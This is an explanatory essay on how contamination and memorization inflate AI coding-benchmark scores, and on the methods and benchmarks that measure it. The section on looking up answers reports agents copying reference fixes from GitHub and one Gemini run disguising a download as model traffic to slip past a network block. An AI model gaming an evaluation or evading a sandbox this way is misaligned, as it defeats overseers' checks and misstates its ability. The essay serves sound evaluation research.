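OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from Django, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the working that a model generates before its answer, included a guess that `edit_only` had been added "around 4.1 or 4.2" and a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1.

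This case is unusually informative because the remembered detail appears while the model is solving the task. The source of the detail is less clear. Django's release notes describe the change, so GPT-5.2 could have known about the parameter without having seen the benchmark task. A programmer who follows Django might have known about it too.

OpenAI then searched for contamination systematically by having GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each Verified task over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the reference fix and the tests, and it could change its approach after each reply. Another model judged how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples vary in strength as evidence of contamination.

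Gemini 3 Flash gave the clearest evidence of having already seen a bug. Given only the task's ID, it recited the issue and the fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in the pattern that Django uses to check usernames, and gave the correct line numbers.

GPT-5.2 received part of a Django issue title, "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It named the right file and function and gave the exact condition that the fix added, `if username is None or password is None`. The title mentions the username check but not the password check. OpenAI describes the answer as the exact reference fix, but GPT-5.2 put the condition in the wrong place. The real fix has it after the code that looks for the username under another name, such as an email field. GPT-5.2 put it before that code, where it could reject valid logins. The model apparently remembered the line better than it understood its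 purpose.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix had deleted these lines, and GPT-5's question had already mentioned that the fix stopped an automatic conversion. The quotation is good evidence that Claude had seen the old file, but weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

Another weakness of the audit is that GPT-5, which asked the questions, knew the fixes and could have hinted at them, much as Clever Hans's questioners unknowingly cued the horse. OpenAI had another model check that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and staff reviewed the strongest examples by hand, but a questioner without access to the fixes would have been a better safeguard. OpenAI also published examples rather than a rate, so we can't tell from the audit how much contamination raised the models' scores.

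*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) measures how often models produce details of SWE-bench Verified tasks that they have not yet been shown. Human experts divided each issue into pieces and showed them to a model one by one, starting with the most general, and checked for such details after each piece. Every model produced them on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled details of the fix or its tests on more than 18%. The estimate of contamination therefore depends heavily on what counts as remembering. The model may also have inferred some details of the issue from the pieces it had already seen.

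If a model fails to recite a fix, that proves little, since a different prompt might have worked.

### Measuring how predictable the code is

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so researchers can measure how well it predicts a piece of code without asking it to recite anything. The usual measure is the average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

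Here n is the number of tokens in the code, and p is the probability the model gives each correct token, given the tokens before it. Code would score 0 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. Code the model has seen many times should score lower than similar code it has never seen.

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, applied this measure to the repaired files from several sets of bugs and to projects from 2024. An older model, codegen-multi, scored 0.15 on Defects4J, a widely used collection of Java bugs, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for each correct token. Its score on the new Java projects was 5.63 times as high, which corresponds to about 43%. When Ramos and colleagues gave codegen-multi the beginning of one repaired function, it reproduced the next 12 lines of the solution exactly,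 including the comments.

Llama 3.1, a later model trained on far more text, showed much less evidence of memorization. With the 70-billion-parameter version, a newer set of Java bugs scored 1.27 times as high as Defects4J, compared with 3.82 times with codegen-multi. Ramos and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data are less prone to memorizing any one part of it.

Later models can still reproduce a lot of code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) compared programs that models had written from specifications with the public projects the specifications were based on. In 13 of 186 tasks, more than 75% of the 12-token sequences in Claude Fable 5's code, and up to 98%, also appeared in the original project.

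A model can assign code a low NLL without having memorized it, because much code is conventional and any good model will predict it well. Even on the 2024 projects, the models Ramos and colleagues tested predicted the next five tokens exactly almost half the time. The new projects may also differ in style from the older ones, which would make them harder to predict even if the model had memorized nothing. Ramos and colleagues also point out that finding a file in the training data shows that the model has seen it, not that it has memorized it.

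The measure also needs a model's internal probabilities. Researchers can calculate these for open models, but the companies behind closed models generally provide only the text. Researchers therefore can't use the measure on many of the models people most want to check.

Even with full access, likelihood is a poor guide to whether a model has seen a particular fix. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tested four likelihood-based methods on three open models whose training data they could search. They measured how often each method ranked a bug whose fix was in the data above one whose fix was not. The methods did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Several were much better at recognizing whole repositories.

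This is probably because a fix can be tiny. One Astropy fix only replaces the value `1` with `right`, which barely affects how predictable the surrounding code is.

### Searching the repository's history

Wu and colleagues' own method, BenchChecker, combines a test of the model with a search of the project's public history. It needs only text output from the model, so it also works on closed models.

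BenchChecker first tests whether the project was in the model's training data. It looks for snippets of code that recur within the project and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. The model receives the start of each snippet, and a hit means that it produces the missing word. If a model that had never seen the project would get a hit with probability P₀, then the probability of getting at least k hits from n snippets by chance is

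p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i snippets from n. Suppose a researcher tries 20 snippets and the chance rate is 0.1. A model that had never seen the project would get two hits on average. If the model gets six, p is about 0.011, so luck would produce a result this good only about once in 90 attempts.

The answer depends heavily on the chance rate. Java code is more repetitive than Python, and Wu and colleagues found that a rate of about 0.2 worked best for it. At that rate, the same six hits give a p of about 0.20, which is too high to count as evidence. The formula also assumes that the snippets are independent. If all six hits came from copies of the same passage, they would amount to one hit. BenchChecker removes near-duplicates to reduce this problem and gives more weight to rarer, less predictable words.

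BenchChecker then tests whether the fix was still in the project at the model's training cutoff. Without using the model, it compares the fix with the last version of the code before the cutoff, because companies usually train on recent copies of a project. If the two are similar enough, BenchChecker marks the task as contaminated. If the comparison is inconclusive, it inserts the code from that version into the buggy program and runs the tests.

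On the three open models, the combined method ranked contaminated tasks above clean ones about 90% of the time. It wrongly flagged at most about one clean task in ten. Most of the fixes its history search missed had disappeared from the project before the cutoff but survived in older copies that were also in the training data. It also can't detect contamination through text, such as a discussion in which someone explains the fix.

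Every closed model passed the first test for every project in the two benchmarks that Wu and colleagues examined. For these models, whether a task counts as contaminated therefore depends only on the history search, which uses the project's history and the model's cutoff date. Wu and colleagues sometimes had to estimate that date. BenchChecker can therefore show that a model was very probably trained on a fix, but not that the model memorized it.

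None of these methods covers an agent that finds the fix while working on the task. Test designers can prevent this by blocking network access and removing project history from after the issue, as in the set-up described on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) uses a locked test for a similar purpose, but acknowledges that this can't stop a model from using what it memorized in training.

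### How much does contamination raise scores?

Wu and colleagues removed the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified and recalculated the scores of published systems. They report that systems from 2023 lost about 40% of their original score, compared with about 5% for systems from 2025.

Part of this small loss is due to the remaining tasks being harder, rather than to memory. Bugs that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 8% of the full set but about 14% of the remaining tasks. The fourth column below shows the score each model would have if it kept its original success rate at each difficulty level.

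| Model and release date | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks | Expected from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | 68.2% | 58.9% | 64.9% |
| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 68.7% |

After this adjustment, GPT-4 still has a gap of seven points, about a third of its original score. The gap for Doubao-Seed, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, is less than two points, but Doubao-Seed is the most favourable case. Before the adjustment, the other 2025 models that Wu and colleagues list lost between 9% and 15% of their scores, so the general decline is convincing but the figure of 5% is not typical.

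Wu and colleagues also found that contamination matters more for harder bugs. The ten best systems lost 20% to 29% of their scores on bugs that would take one to four hours to fix, and usually less than 10% on easier ones. Models may well rely more on memory when a bug is hard to work out. But for most systems, only 25 of the harder bugs remained after filtering. Doubao-Seed solved nine of them, compared with about 11 expected from its original success rate. The ten systems were also tested on nearly the same bugs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

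A second benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, gave a similar result. On its Java tasks, the ten best systems lost about 40% of their scores on medium-difficulty bugs and 20% on easy ones. These sets are also small, but the repeated pattern is less likely to be due to chance.

All of these estimates may also be biased by which tasks count as "clean". Almost every fix in SWE-bench Verified is older than the newer models' training cutoffs, so most of the clean tasks are ones whose fixes developers later removed or rewrote. These bugs may be unusually hard to fix, which would exaggerate the effect of contamination. The models may also have seen some of the fixes in older copies of the code, which would make the estimates too low.

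Anthropic used a different filter for Claude Mythos Preview, according to a published summary of the model's *System Card* (2026). A Claude model estimated how likely each patch was to have come from memory. It looked for distinctive code or comments that matched the reference fix, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. At the standard setting, Anthropic removed 8% to 15% of the problems, and Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. This suggests that copying does not explain most of the improvement, but the filter can only detect memorization that leaves a visible trace in the patch.

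### Does an original-looking patch show reasoning?

One way to look for signs of copying is to compare a model's repair with the reference fix. *SWE Atlas* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. On its code-reorganization tasks, successful patches by Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of 0.51 to the reference solutions, on a scale where 1 means identical. On its test-writing tasks, patches from other models were far less similar. *SWE Atlas* treats these results as a sign that the models were not simply copying, but acknowledges that they do not rule out memorization.

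A model can remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. In the calendar example, the reference fix deletes `- 1` from the loop. A model that remembers only that the loop stops a month early could replace the whole loop with this line:

```python
total = sum(days_in_month(year, m) for m in range(1, month))
```

The patch would look original even though the diagnosis came from memory. Wu and colleagues add that agents often edit their code many times before submitting it, which can remove any remaining resemblance.

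A close match doesn't prove that the model remembered the fix, either. In one task from the web framework Flask, the change requested in the issue is to raise a `ValueError` when a component called a blueprint has an empty name. The reference fix does this in two lines, and any competent programmer would write almost the same ones. A match is much stronger evidence when it includes something arbitrary, such as the wording of a comment.

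### Does a low score rule out memorization?

In *ASAD*, Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026) argue that their debugging system must have been reasoning because it fixed at most 32.5% of the bugs in Defects4J. They say it should have fixed nearly all of them if the models had memorized the solutions.

This would follow only if models memorized either all of a benchmark or none of it. A model that had memorized a third of the fixes and could not repair anything else would score about 33%. The total score limits how many bugs the model can have solved from memory, but we cannot infer from it what share of the successes came from memory. In Wu and colleagues' results, low scores and heavy contamination went together. GPT-4 had solved only 22.4% of SWE-bench Verified, yet it lost a much larger share of its score after filtering than the strongest models did.

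Majdoub and colleagues also point out that their system did better when it chose its team of agents to suit each bug. They think memorization could not produce such consistent gains. But a better-organized system may also make better use of what a model remembers, for example by finding the right place to apply a remembered fix or making several attempts. They also cite Ramos and colleagues, who found little memorization in the Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. This is relevant, but the system also ran on models that Ramos and colleagues did not test, and Defects4J showed the strongest signs of memorization of any benchmark in that study.

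### Why a model may still reason about a bug it has seen

A model may still be unable to use a fix it saw in training. Wu and colleagues found 30 SWE-bench Verified bugs that the ten best systems consistently failed to repair, even though the fixes were probably in their training data. In 16 of these cases, the models looked for the fault in the wrong place. One Django bug needed a one-line change to a function that returns the name of a time zone. Doubao-Seed instead rewrote a different function in another file, so if it had memorized the real fix, the issue description did not trigger recall.

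Models also solve many bugs whose fixes BenchChecker did not flag. Among bugs that would take an engineer 15 minutes to an hour, Doubao-Seed repaired 132 of the 170 flagged ones (78%) and 73 of the 91 others (80%). Since it did just as well on bugs whose fixes it was unlikely to have had a chance to memorize, it could probably have repaired most of the flagged bugs without memory, though it may have remembered some of the fixes.

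A model that recalls a fix may still test it against the evidence before keeping it. So even if we can prove that a model has seen a bug, we can't conclude that it skipped the reasoning.

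## Can models diagnose faults that were not in their training data?

Models cannot recall the fix for a held-out task, because the task is newer than their training data or its solution is private. Current models solve many of these tasks, which is good evidence that they do more than reproduce memorized fixes. Measuring how much worse they do without a memorized fix is harder, because new tasks also differ from old ones in other ways.

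### Bugs reported after the training cutoff

The most common approach is to repeat the SWE-bench method on newer issues. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python projects, which basic filters reduced to about 153,400. Installing each old version of each project so that its tests run is the laborious part, and a language model wrote the instructions for it. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. Running the tests with and without the real fix left 21,336 tasks. The researchers keep adding new issues, and their leaderboard marks results on tasks older than the model's release.

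*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) automated the same work and produced 1,319 tasks from issues created between January 2024 and April 2025. Old code often breaks with current versions of the libraries it needs, so the installer can use only versions that existed when the issue was open.

Tasks like these do not stay new, because later models may train on their fixes. Because the process is automated, nobody checks each task by hand. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to judge whether an issue is clear enough to solve, and it agreed with human reviewers on 79% of test examples. Giving every issue the more common label would have matched them on 80%. The researchers acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower every model's score.

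### How much of the drop is lost memory?

Models usually score lower on fresh tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that the same agent and model consistently did worse on their tasks than on SWE-bench. The table below compares scores on SWE-bench Verified with scores on fresh tasks from SWE-rebench in 2025 and 2026. Badertdinov and colleagues ran both tests for 2025. The 2026 fresh scores come from the project's leaderboard, SWE-rebench (2026), which used 57 bugs from February. The 2026 Verified scores come from a leaderboard by the testing company Vals AI (2026).

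| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tested in 2025* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March version) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December version) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 82% |
| *Tested in 2026* | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 65.3% | 84% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2% | 54.6% | 74% |
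| GLM 5 | 71.4% | 62.8% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0% | 58.5% | 84% |

If lost memory caused the whole drop, memory would account for almost half of the March version of DeepSeek-V3's Verified score. But the fresh tasks also come from different projects, and no human screened them for flaws, which can matter a great deal. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that engineers had to repair or remove 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, even though humans had already verified that benchmark.

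Changes in test methods can move scores just as much. Before its February 2026 round, SWE-rebench removed worked examples from the prompt, dropped an 80-step limit and began telling models the names of some functions that the tests call. Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% on the January bugs to 58.5% on the February ones. This rise is larger than any gap in the table, and memory can't explain it because the February bugs were newer.

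With only 57 bugs, chance also affects the score. A model that could solve 65% of all such bugs could easily score anywhere between 53% and 77% on a particular set of 57. The leaderboard's published error for Opus 4.6 is only 0.66 points, but that figure measures variation between repeated runs on the same bugs.

Two earlier results suggest that memory explains only part of the drop. Prathifkumar and colleagues found that Claude 3.5, given a list of files, located the fault about as often on SWE-rebench tasks as on Verified ones. Wu and colleagues compared tasks within SWE-bench Verified, which removes the differences in projects and screening. On bugs that would take an engineer 15 minutes to an hour, filtering out contaminated tasks lowered the scores of 2023 systems by 55.8% but barely changed those of 2025 systems. Most of the 2026 gap therefore probably comes from the tasks and test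 methods, though memory could still account for several points.

Splitting one collection of bugs at the training cutoff is a cleaner way to measure how much agents benefit from fixes they may have seen in training. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) did this with 534 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Agents matched the developers' fix up to 25% more often for bugs fixed before the cutoff than for bugs fixed after it. A patch counted as a match only if its structure and logic were identical to those of the developers' fix, apart from variable names.

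Such a strict measure detects recall well, but it is a weaker test of whether agents can repair new bugs. In the main test, agents stopped 74% of the crashes on the first attempt, but only about 20% of their patches closely matched the developers' fixes. Most of the patches that worked were therefore not copies, although a patch can stop a crash and break something else. The kernel also changes quickly, so the later bugs may have been harder for reasons unrelated to recall.

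Scores do not always fall after a model's training cutoff. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to rediscover published research findings, and found no consistent advantage for older findings among tasks of similar difficulty. *Test of Time* (2025) found that models' accuracy on science questions was on average 2.2 percentage points higher after the cutoff than before it. Neither result is about debugging, but both show why a comparison by date should also check whether the old and new tasks are equally difficult. If the new tasks are easier, scores could hold steady even though the model can no longer rely on memorized answers. Harder new tasks could lower scores even if the model never relied on memory.

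### Private code and newly written tasks

Test designers can also use code that models are unlikely to have seen. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) has 276 problems from startups' private code and another 858 that are kept secret. Its 731 public problems come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. These terms may discourage companies from training on the code, but they don't prevent it.

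Private tasks stay useful for longer than tasks selected by date, but outsiders can't inspect them to check whether a task that a model failed was fair. Private code can also contain familiar bugs, since programmers at startups make the same mistakes as other programmers.

Experts can write new problems instead of collecting old ones. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) keeps 76 of its 100 expert-written tasks private and checks them for similarity to 93 public datasets. It chose the released tasks partly because they were hard for current models, so low scores on those tasks do not show that models fail on unfamiliar bugs in general.

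New questions about public code can test a model's diagnosis rather than its patch. In one task from *SWE Atlas*, the agent has to explain why an email-forwarding service sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 reproduced the fault by setting up the service's database, creating two contacts with the same reply address and sending four test replies. It still failed the task because it never tested a reply that matched no contact. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and never reproduced the fault.

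GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate on these questions, 40.8%, but an answer fails if it misses a single point, so many failed answers may contain a largely correct diagnosis. The most common problem among the Claude models' failures (46%) was explaining the code without evidence from running it. Such an explanation could come from tracing the code or from recognizing a familiar pattern, and the missing evidence would have helped to tell which.

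### Faults that researchers plant

Researchers can easily make new bugs by breaking working code. They might change `<` to `<=`, delete a check or swap two arguments, then keep the change if a test fails. They know exactly where each fault is and can produce as many as they need. Zhang and colleagues list one such collection, SWE-smith, with 50,000 artificial tasks from 128 repositories, but caution that artificial tasks may be less complex than the bugs people write.

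A model could also fix a planted fault from memory. Suppose the calendar library had always been correct and a researcher added the `- 1`. The bug is new, but its fix is the original line, which may be in the training data. A model that had memorized the library could restore that line without working out what the loop does. Planting the fault in private code avoids this, and rewriting the surrounding code makes it less likely.

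The opposite test removes the fault and keeps the bug report. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) applied the reference fix to 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then asked agents to handle the original bug reports. The agents should have left the code alone, but they changed it in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, often without trying to reproduce the bug.

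The researchers also tried 150 tasks in which a weaker model's patch had failed to fix the bug. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left this faulty code alone 71% of the time and the correct code 65% of the time. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 77% and 61%. The two sets contain different bugs, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but an agent that checked the evidence should have left the correct code alone far more often than the faulty code.

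Another possible cause, besides memory, is that training mostly rewards agents for producing patches, which may teach them to edit code whether or not it has a fault. When the instructions said that making no change was acceptable if the bug was gone, Sonnet 4.6 left the correct code unchanged 80.5% of the time, but it also left more of the faulty code unchanged.

### Looking up the answer during the task

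Testing a model on a bug newer than its training data does not rule out retrieval if the agent can find the fix while it works. By the time researchers turn a bug into a test, its fix is usually online. The agent may also find the fix offline, because a project's repository stores its history, and a copy of the buggy version can include later commits (saved changes) that contain the fix if nobody removes them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that this happened in both SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro.

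The same paper found that a frontier model had copied reference fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them, so about a third of the original successes had depended on lookup. The model didn't need to download the other fixes, which it may have worked out by reasoning or remembered from training.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a similar result from another revision of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. After its makers blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. If the change had been due to chance, the two numbers should have been much closer.

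*SWE-Bench Pro V2* keeps models from looking up the fix by blocking all network access except the connection to the model. It also removes the fix from the project's history and turns off web search tools that run on other machines. Without the network block, 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs contacted sites that host code, and 25 of them downloaded the project they were supposed to repair. In one run with the block on, Gemini disguised a download request as traffic to the model, but the block stopped it.

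With the lock in place, frontier systems solved almost every task. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained after the repairs, and the weakest system tested, Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. On the 51 hardest tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%. The lock prevents the systems from looking up the public fixes, but those fixes are older than the models, so memory from training could still have helped.

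Some details of the repairs suggest that not all of these successes came from memory. One task asks for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name `Sample`, but the original instructions didn't say to remove `.app` from `Sample.app`. The real fix removes it, so a model reciting that fix would have passed. Every system failed until the engineers added the missing requirement, after which all five tested systems passed. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any earlier system.

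This is evidence that the models were following the instructions on those tasks rather than reciting the fix. It is weaker evidence about the other tasks, because engineers often found faulty instructions by examining failures. They would have had less reason to look at a task with faulty instructions if a model had passed it from memory.

### DDBench and faults in distributed systems

A distributed system consists of several programs, often on different computers, that work together by exchanging messages. Some faults appear only when messages arrive in a particular order, so reading the code may not be enough to find the cause. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 past bugs from 13 open-source distributed systems. Of these, 14 can each be traced to a single process, 15 are in a middle group, and 31 are in the hardest group, which requires reasoning about several interacting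 processes.

Every model attempted each bug under two conditions. In the symptom-only condition, it received the code and a description of what went wrong. In the other condition, it also received one to three short files of debugging context, such as logs, stack traces (lists of the functions running when a program failed) or notes on suspicious code. A hidden test checked whether the patch worked. The patch did not have to resemble the developers' fix.

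The table shows results on the 31 hardest bugs for the six models that also had published SWE-bench Verified scores.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Symptom only | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| GLM 5 | 77.8% | 29.0% | 45.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 77.0% | 41.9% | 67.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 32.3% | 38.7% |
| GLM 4.7 | 73.8% | 9.7% | 48.4% |

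These models are within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but 42 points apart on the symptom-only bugs. The spread across all ten models that Yan and colleagues tested was 45 points. They take this as a sign that DDBench requires a kind of reasoning that SWE-bench Verified does not measure.

That may be right, but with 31 bugs, each one changes a model's score by more than three percentage points. Only six of the 15 pairs of models differed by more than chance would readily explain, and five of those pairs included GLM 4.7. The scores are also probably out of date. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI measured 78.2% for Opus 4.6 and 97.0% for the later Opus 5.

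#### What the extra context did

Adding context raised the average pass rate on the hardest bugs from 31% to 50%, a gain of 19 points, and all ten models improved. Of the 310 paired runs on these bugs, 72 changed from failure to success and 13 from success to failure. The gain was 14.7 points on bugs of middle difficulty and 9.3 on the easiest, where models could often find the cause from the symptom alone.

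A model that recalled a fix from memory would benefit little from a log, so this gain is evidence that many diagnoses depended on the facts of the case. The clearest example is a bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates other programs. After a crash, some of its data had outdated access permissions. Nine of the ten models failed when they had only the symptom and the code. All ten succeeded when they also received the table of permissions as it stood after the crash.

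Context can also shorten a search that a model could complete without it. In a bug from a system called Raft, part of the program waited forever for another part that had already stopped. The added context was a list of what each part was doing, which pointed to the blocked operation. With this list, four more models solved the bug, and Kimi K2.5 needed 36 steps instead of 225.

Still, the context could have prompted recall by giving the model a more specific cue than the symptom did. Some files may also have contained part of the diagnosis, which would leave the model less to work out. The rules excluded the fix and any direct pointer to it, but one published example names a function, gives its line numbers and describes a questionable value that the code passes to it.

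#### When accurate context misled a strong model

Opus 4.6 did worse on a bug in the database Kvrocks because its context included the correct information that disk use had passed the test's limit of 512 MB. The main database's disk filled up because one thread (a part of a program that runs alongside others) got stuck while sending data to a slow copy of the database, so the main database kept old log files that it would normally have deleted.

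By coincidence, Kvrocks also has a default limit of 512 MB for its log files. Opus 4.6 returned to that number or the log limit in 52 of its 205 reasoning steps. At step 128 it identified the stuck thread as the mechanism, but at step 158 it attributed the fault to the settings. Its final patch only lowered the defaults and failed. Without the context, the same model had changed the faulty thread's code after 49 steps and passed.

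The matching number was a surface cue that led the model to drop a diagnosis it had already reached from the code. One run is not enough to tell how common this is. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the patches that passed without context lacked important parts of the developers' fix and stayed under the test's limit by only about 6%.

#### Had the models seen these bugs?

Every DDBench bug is public and has a published fix, so the models may have trained on the answers. Yan and colleagues compared 204 successful patches from the models with the developers' fixes. Of these, 44 shared no line with the fix. Among the 155 others that their software could fully analyse, five contained the whole fix and 38 were logically equivalent but not identical to it.

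The researchers then examined the 53 patches closest to the originals by hand. Of these, 47 belonged to six bugs that have few natural fixes, so similar patches would be likely even without memorization. Pass rates were almost uncorrelated with the date of the fix (−0.109) or the popularity of the project (+0.014).

Yan and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of memorization but acknowledge that comparing patches can't rule it out. The correlation with date is also weak evidence. If most of the fixes were published before the models' training cutoffs, the models could have seen both the older and newer ones, and no difference would appear between them.

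DDBench also blocks only one kind of lookup. The researchers deleted all later commits, but agents had internet access and were only instructed not to search for the fix. The downloads in the unlocked SWE-Bench Pro runs are a reason to prefer a technical block to an instruction.

### Bugs that nobody had found

If a model finds a bug that nobody knew about, it can't have remembered or looked up a report or fix. This rules out recall of that answer more firmly than any training cutoff date or secret test set. The discovery is convincing only if the developers confirm the bug, because models can also write plausible reports of faults that don't exist. A count of discoveries therefore means little without the share of reports that were correct.

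Finding a bug is also different from diagnosing it. The kernel bugs that Huang and colleagues used came from Syzkaller, a fuzzer, which tries huge numbers of generated inputs until something crashes. Syzkaller has reported more than 6,000 kernel crashes without identifying their causes. A model's discovery of a bug is evidence of reasoning only if the model also identifies the cause in a way that a lucky input or a broad search would not explain.

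The benchmark also accepts crashes that Syzkaller found but developers have not yet fixed. An agent that repairs one of these cannot be copying the official fix. But there is also no known solution to compare its patch with, so the benchmark checks only whether the crash stops.

Even when a model discovers a confirmed fault and explains it correctly, it may simply have applied a familiar pattern in a new place, as Epstein's pigeons did. For example, it could spot the loop over `range(1, month - 1)` in a library written yesterday because it had seen the same mistake in older code.

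Whether this counts as reasoning depends on what the model does after noticing the pattern. The same loop would be correct in a function meant to leave out the previous month. A model that works out what each function should return will report the loop only where it is a fault, while one that only matches the pattern will report it in both functions. Researchers can test for this by mixing real faults with harmless code that looks like them and counting the false alarms.

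## Does the diagnosis survive when the code looks different but behaves the same?

Renaming a program's variables should not stop a model that traces the code from finding a bug, but it may stop one that memorized the text of the fix. In several large tests based on this difference, models usually did worse on the altered code. The drop is difficult to attribute to memorization, because altered code can also be harder to understand.

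### Changing the code but keeping the bug

The faulty calendar function could be rewritten like this:

```python
def ordinal(y, mo, d):
    count = d
    i = 1
    while i < mo - 1:
        count += days_in_month(y, i)
        i += 1
    return count
```

The altered code still returns 32 for 1 March 2023, and deleting the `- 1` still fixes it. A model could repair it by recalling a similar bug, so success on such code rules out little besides word-for-word recall.

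Researchers usually check altered code by running the benchmark's tests on it. The tests that failed because of the bug should still fail, and the others should still pass. This check can miss mistakes in code that the tests don't run.

Rewriting code in a large project can easily change its behavior by mistake, as Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*. Replacing `a + b` with `b + a` is harmless if both are numbers, but if they are pieces of text, it joins them in the wrong order. Some programs also inspect their own code while running, so even adding an unused function can change what they do. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 types of change everywhere they could in three projects with about 43,000 tests, and no test result changed.

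### SchrodingerRepo's four levels

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* presents a test called SchrodingerRepo, which alters SWE-bench tasks at four levels:

1. A language model rewords the bug report, and a second model checks that no necessary information is missing.
2. The project's files, classes and functions get new names. `QuerySet`, for example, becomes `LedgerSuite`. Each part of a name has a fixed replacement, so `Query` can become `Ledger` in other names too.
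3. Functions and classes appear in a different order within a file.
4. The code around the fault takes a different form that does the same thing.

Renaming leaves the real files untouched. A translation program changes the names in everything the agent reads, including the bug report, and changes them back in the commands the agent sends. The third and fourth levels alter the real files, but only those the reference fix also changes. Human reviewers compared 100 altered tasks from each level with the originals.

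The table shows pass rates on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Original | Reworded report | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

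With all four levels together, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest drop, Gemini's, comes from 300 tasks that the researchers chose for showing the strongest signs of contamination, so it isn't comparable with the others.

Renaming had by far the largest effect. It accounted for DeepSeek's entire drop and for 7.4 points of GPT-5.1's 8.4-point drop. Rewording the bug report made little difference, which suggests the models did not depend on its exact wording. The effects of reordering and rewriting were small enough that chance may explain some of them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run researchers pick. SchrodingerRepo averages three altered versions of each task, which reduces this problem.

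### Finding the way around a renamed project

GPT-5.4-mini also took 76% more actions on the altered tasks than on the originals, and DeepSeek more than doubled its number of actions. Over 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the project by listing folders, searching, reading files and running small experiments. DeepSeek explored more than GPT-5.4-mini even on the original tasks, and it lost a smaller share of its successes on the altered ones (8%, against 24% for GPT-5.4-mini).

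In one task, a Django bug overwrites the user's own `get_FOO_display()` method. In the original project, the agent searched for that name in `django/db/models/` and found the faulty code almost at once. In the altered project, the code that generates the method used the name `render_%s_label` and was in an unfamiliar folder. The agent listed the project's files, read tests and settings, and reproduced the bug before fixing it. It took 217 actions instead of 37 and submitted the same patch.

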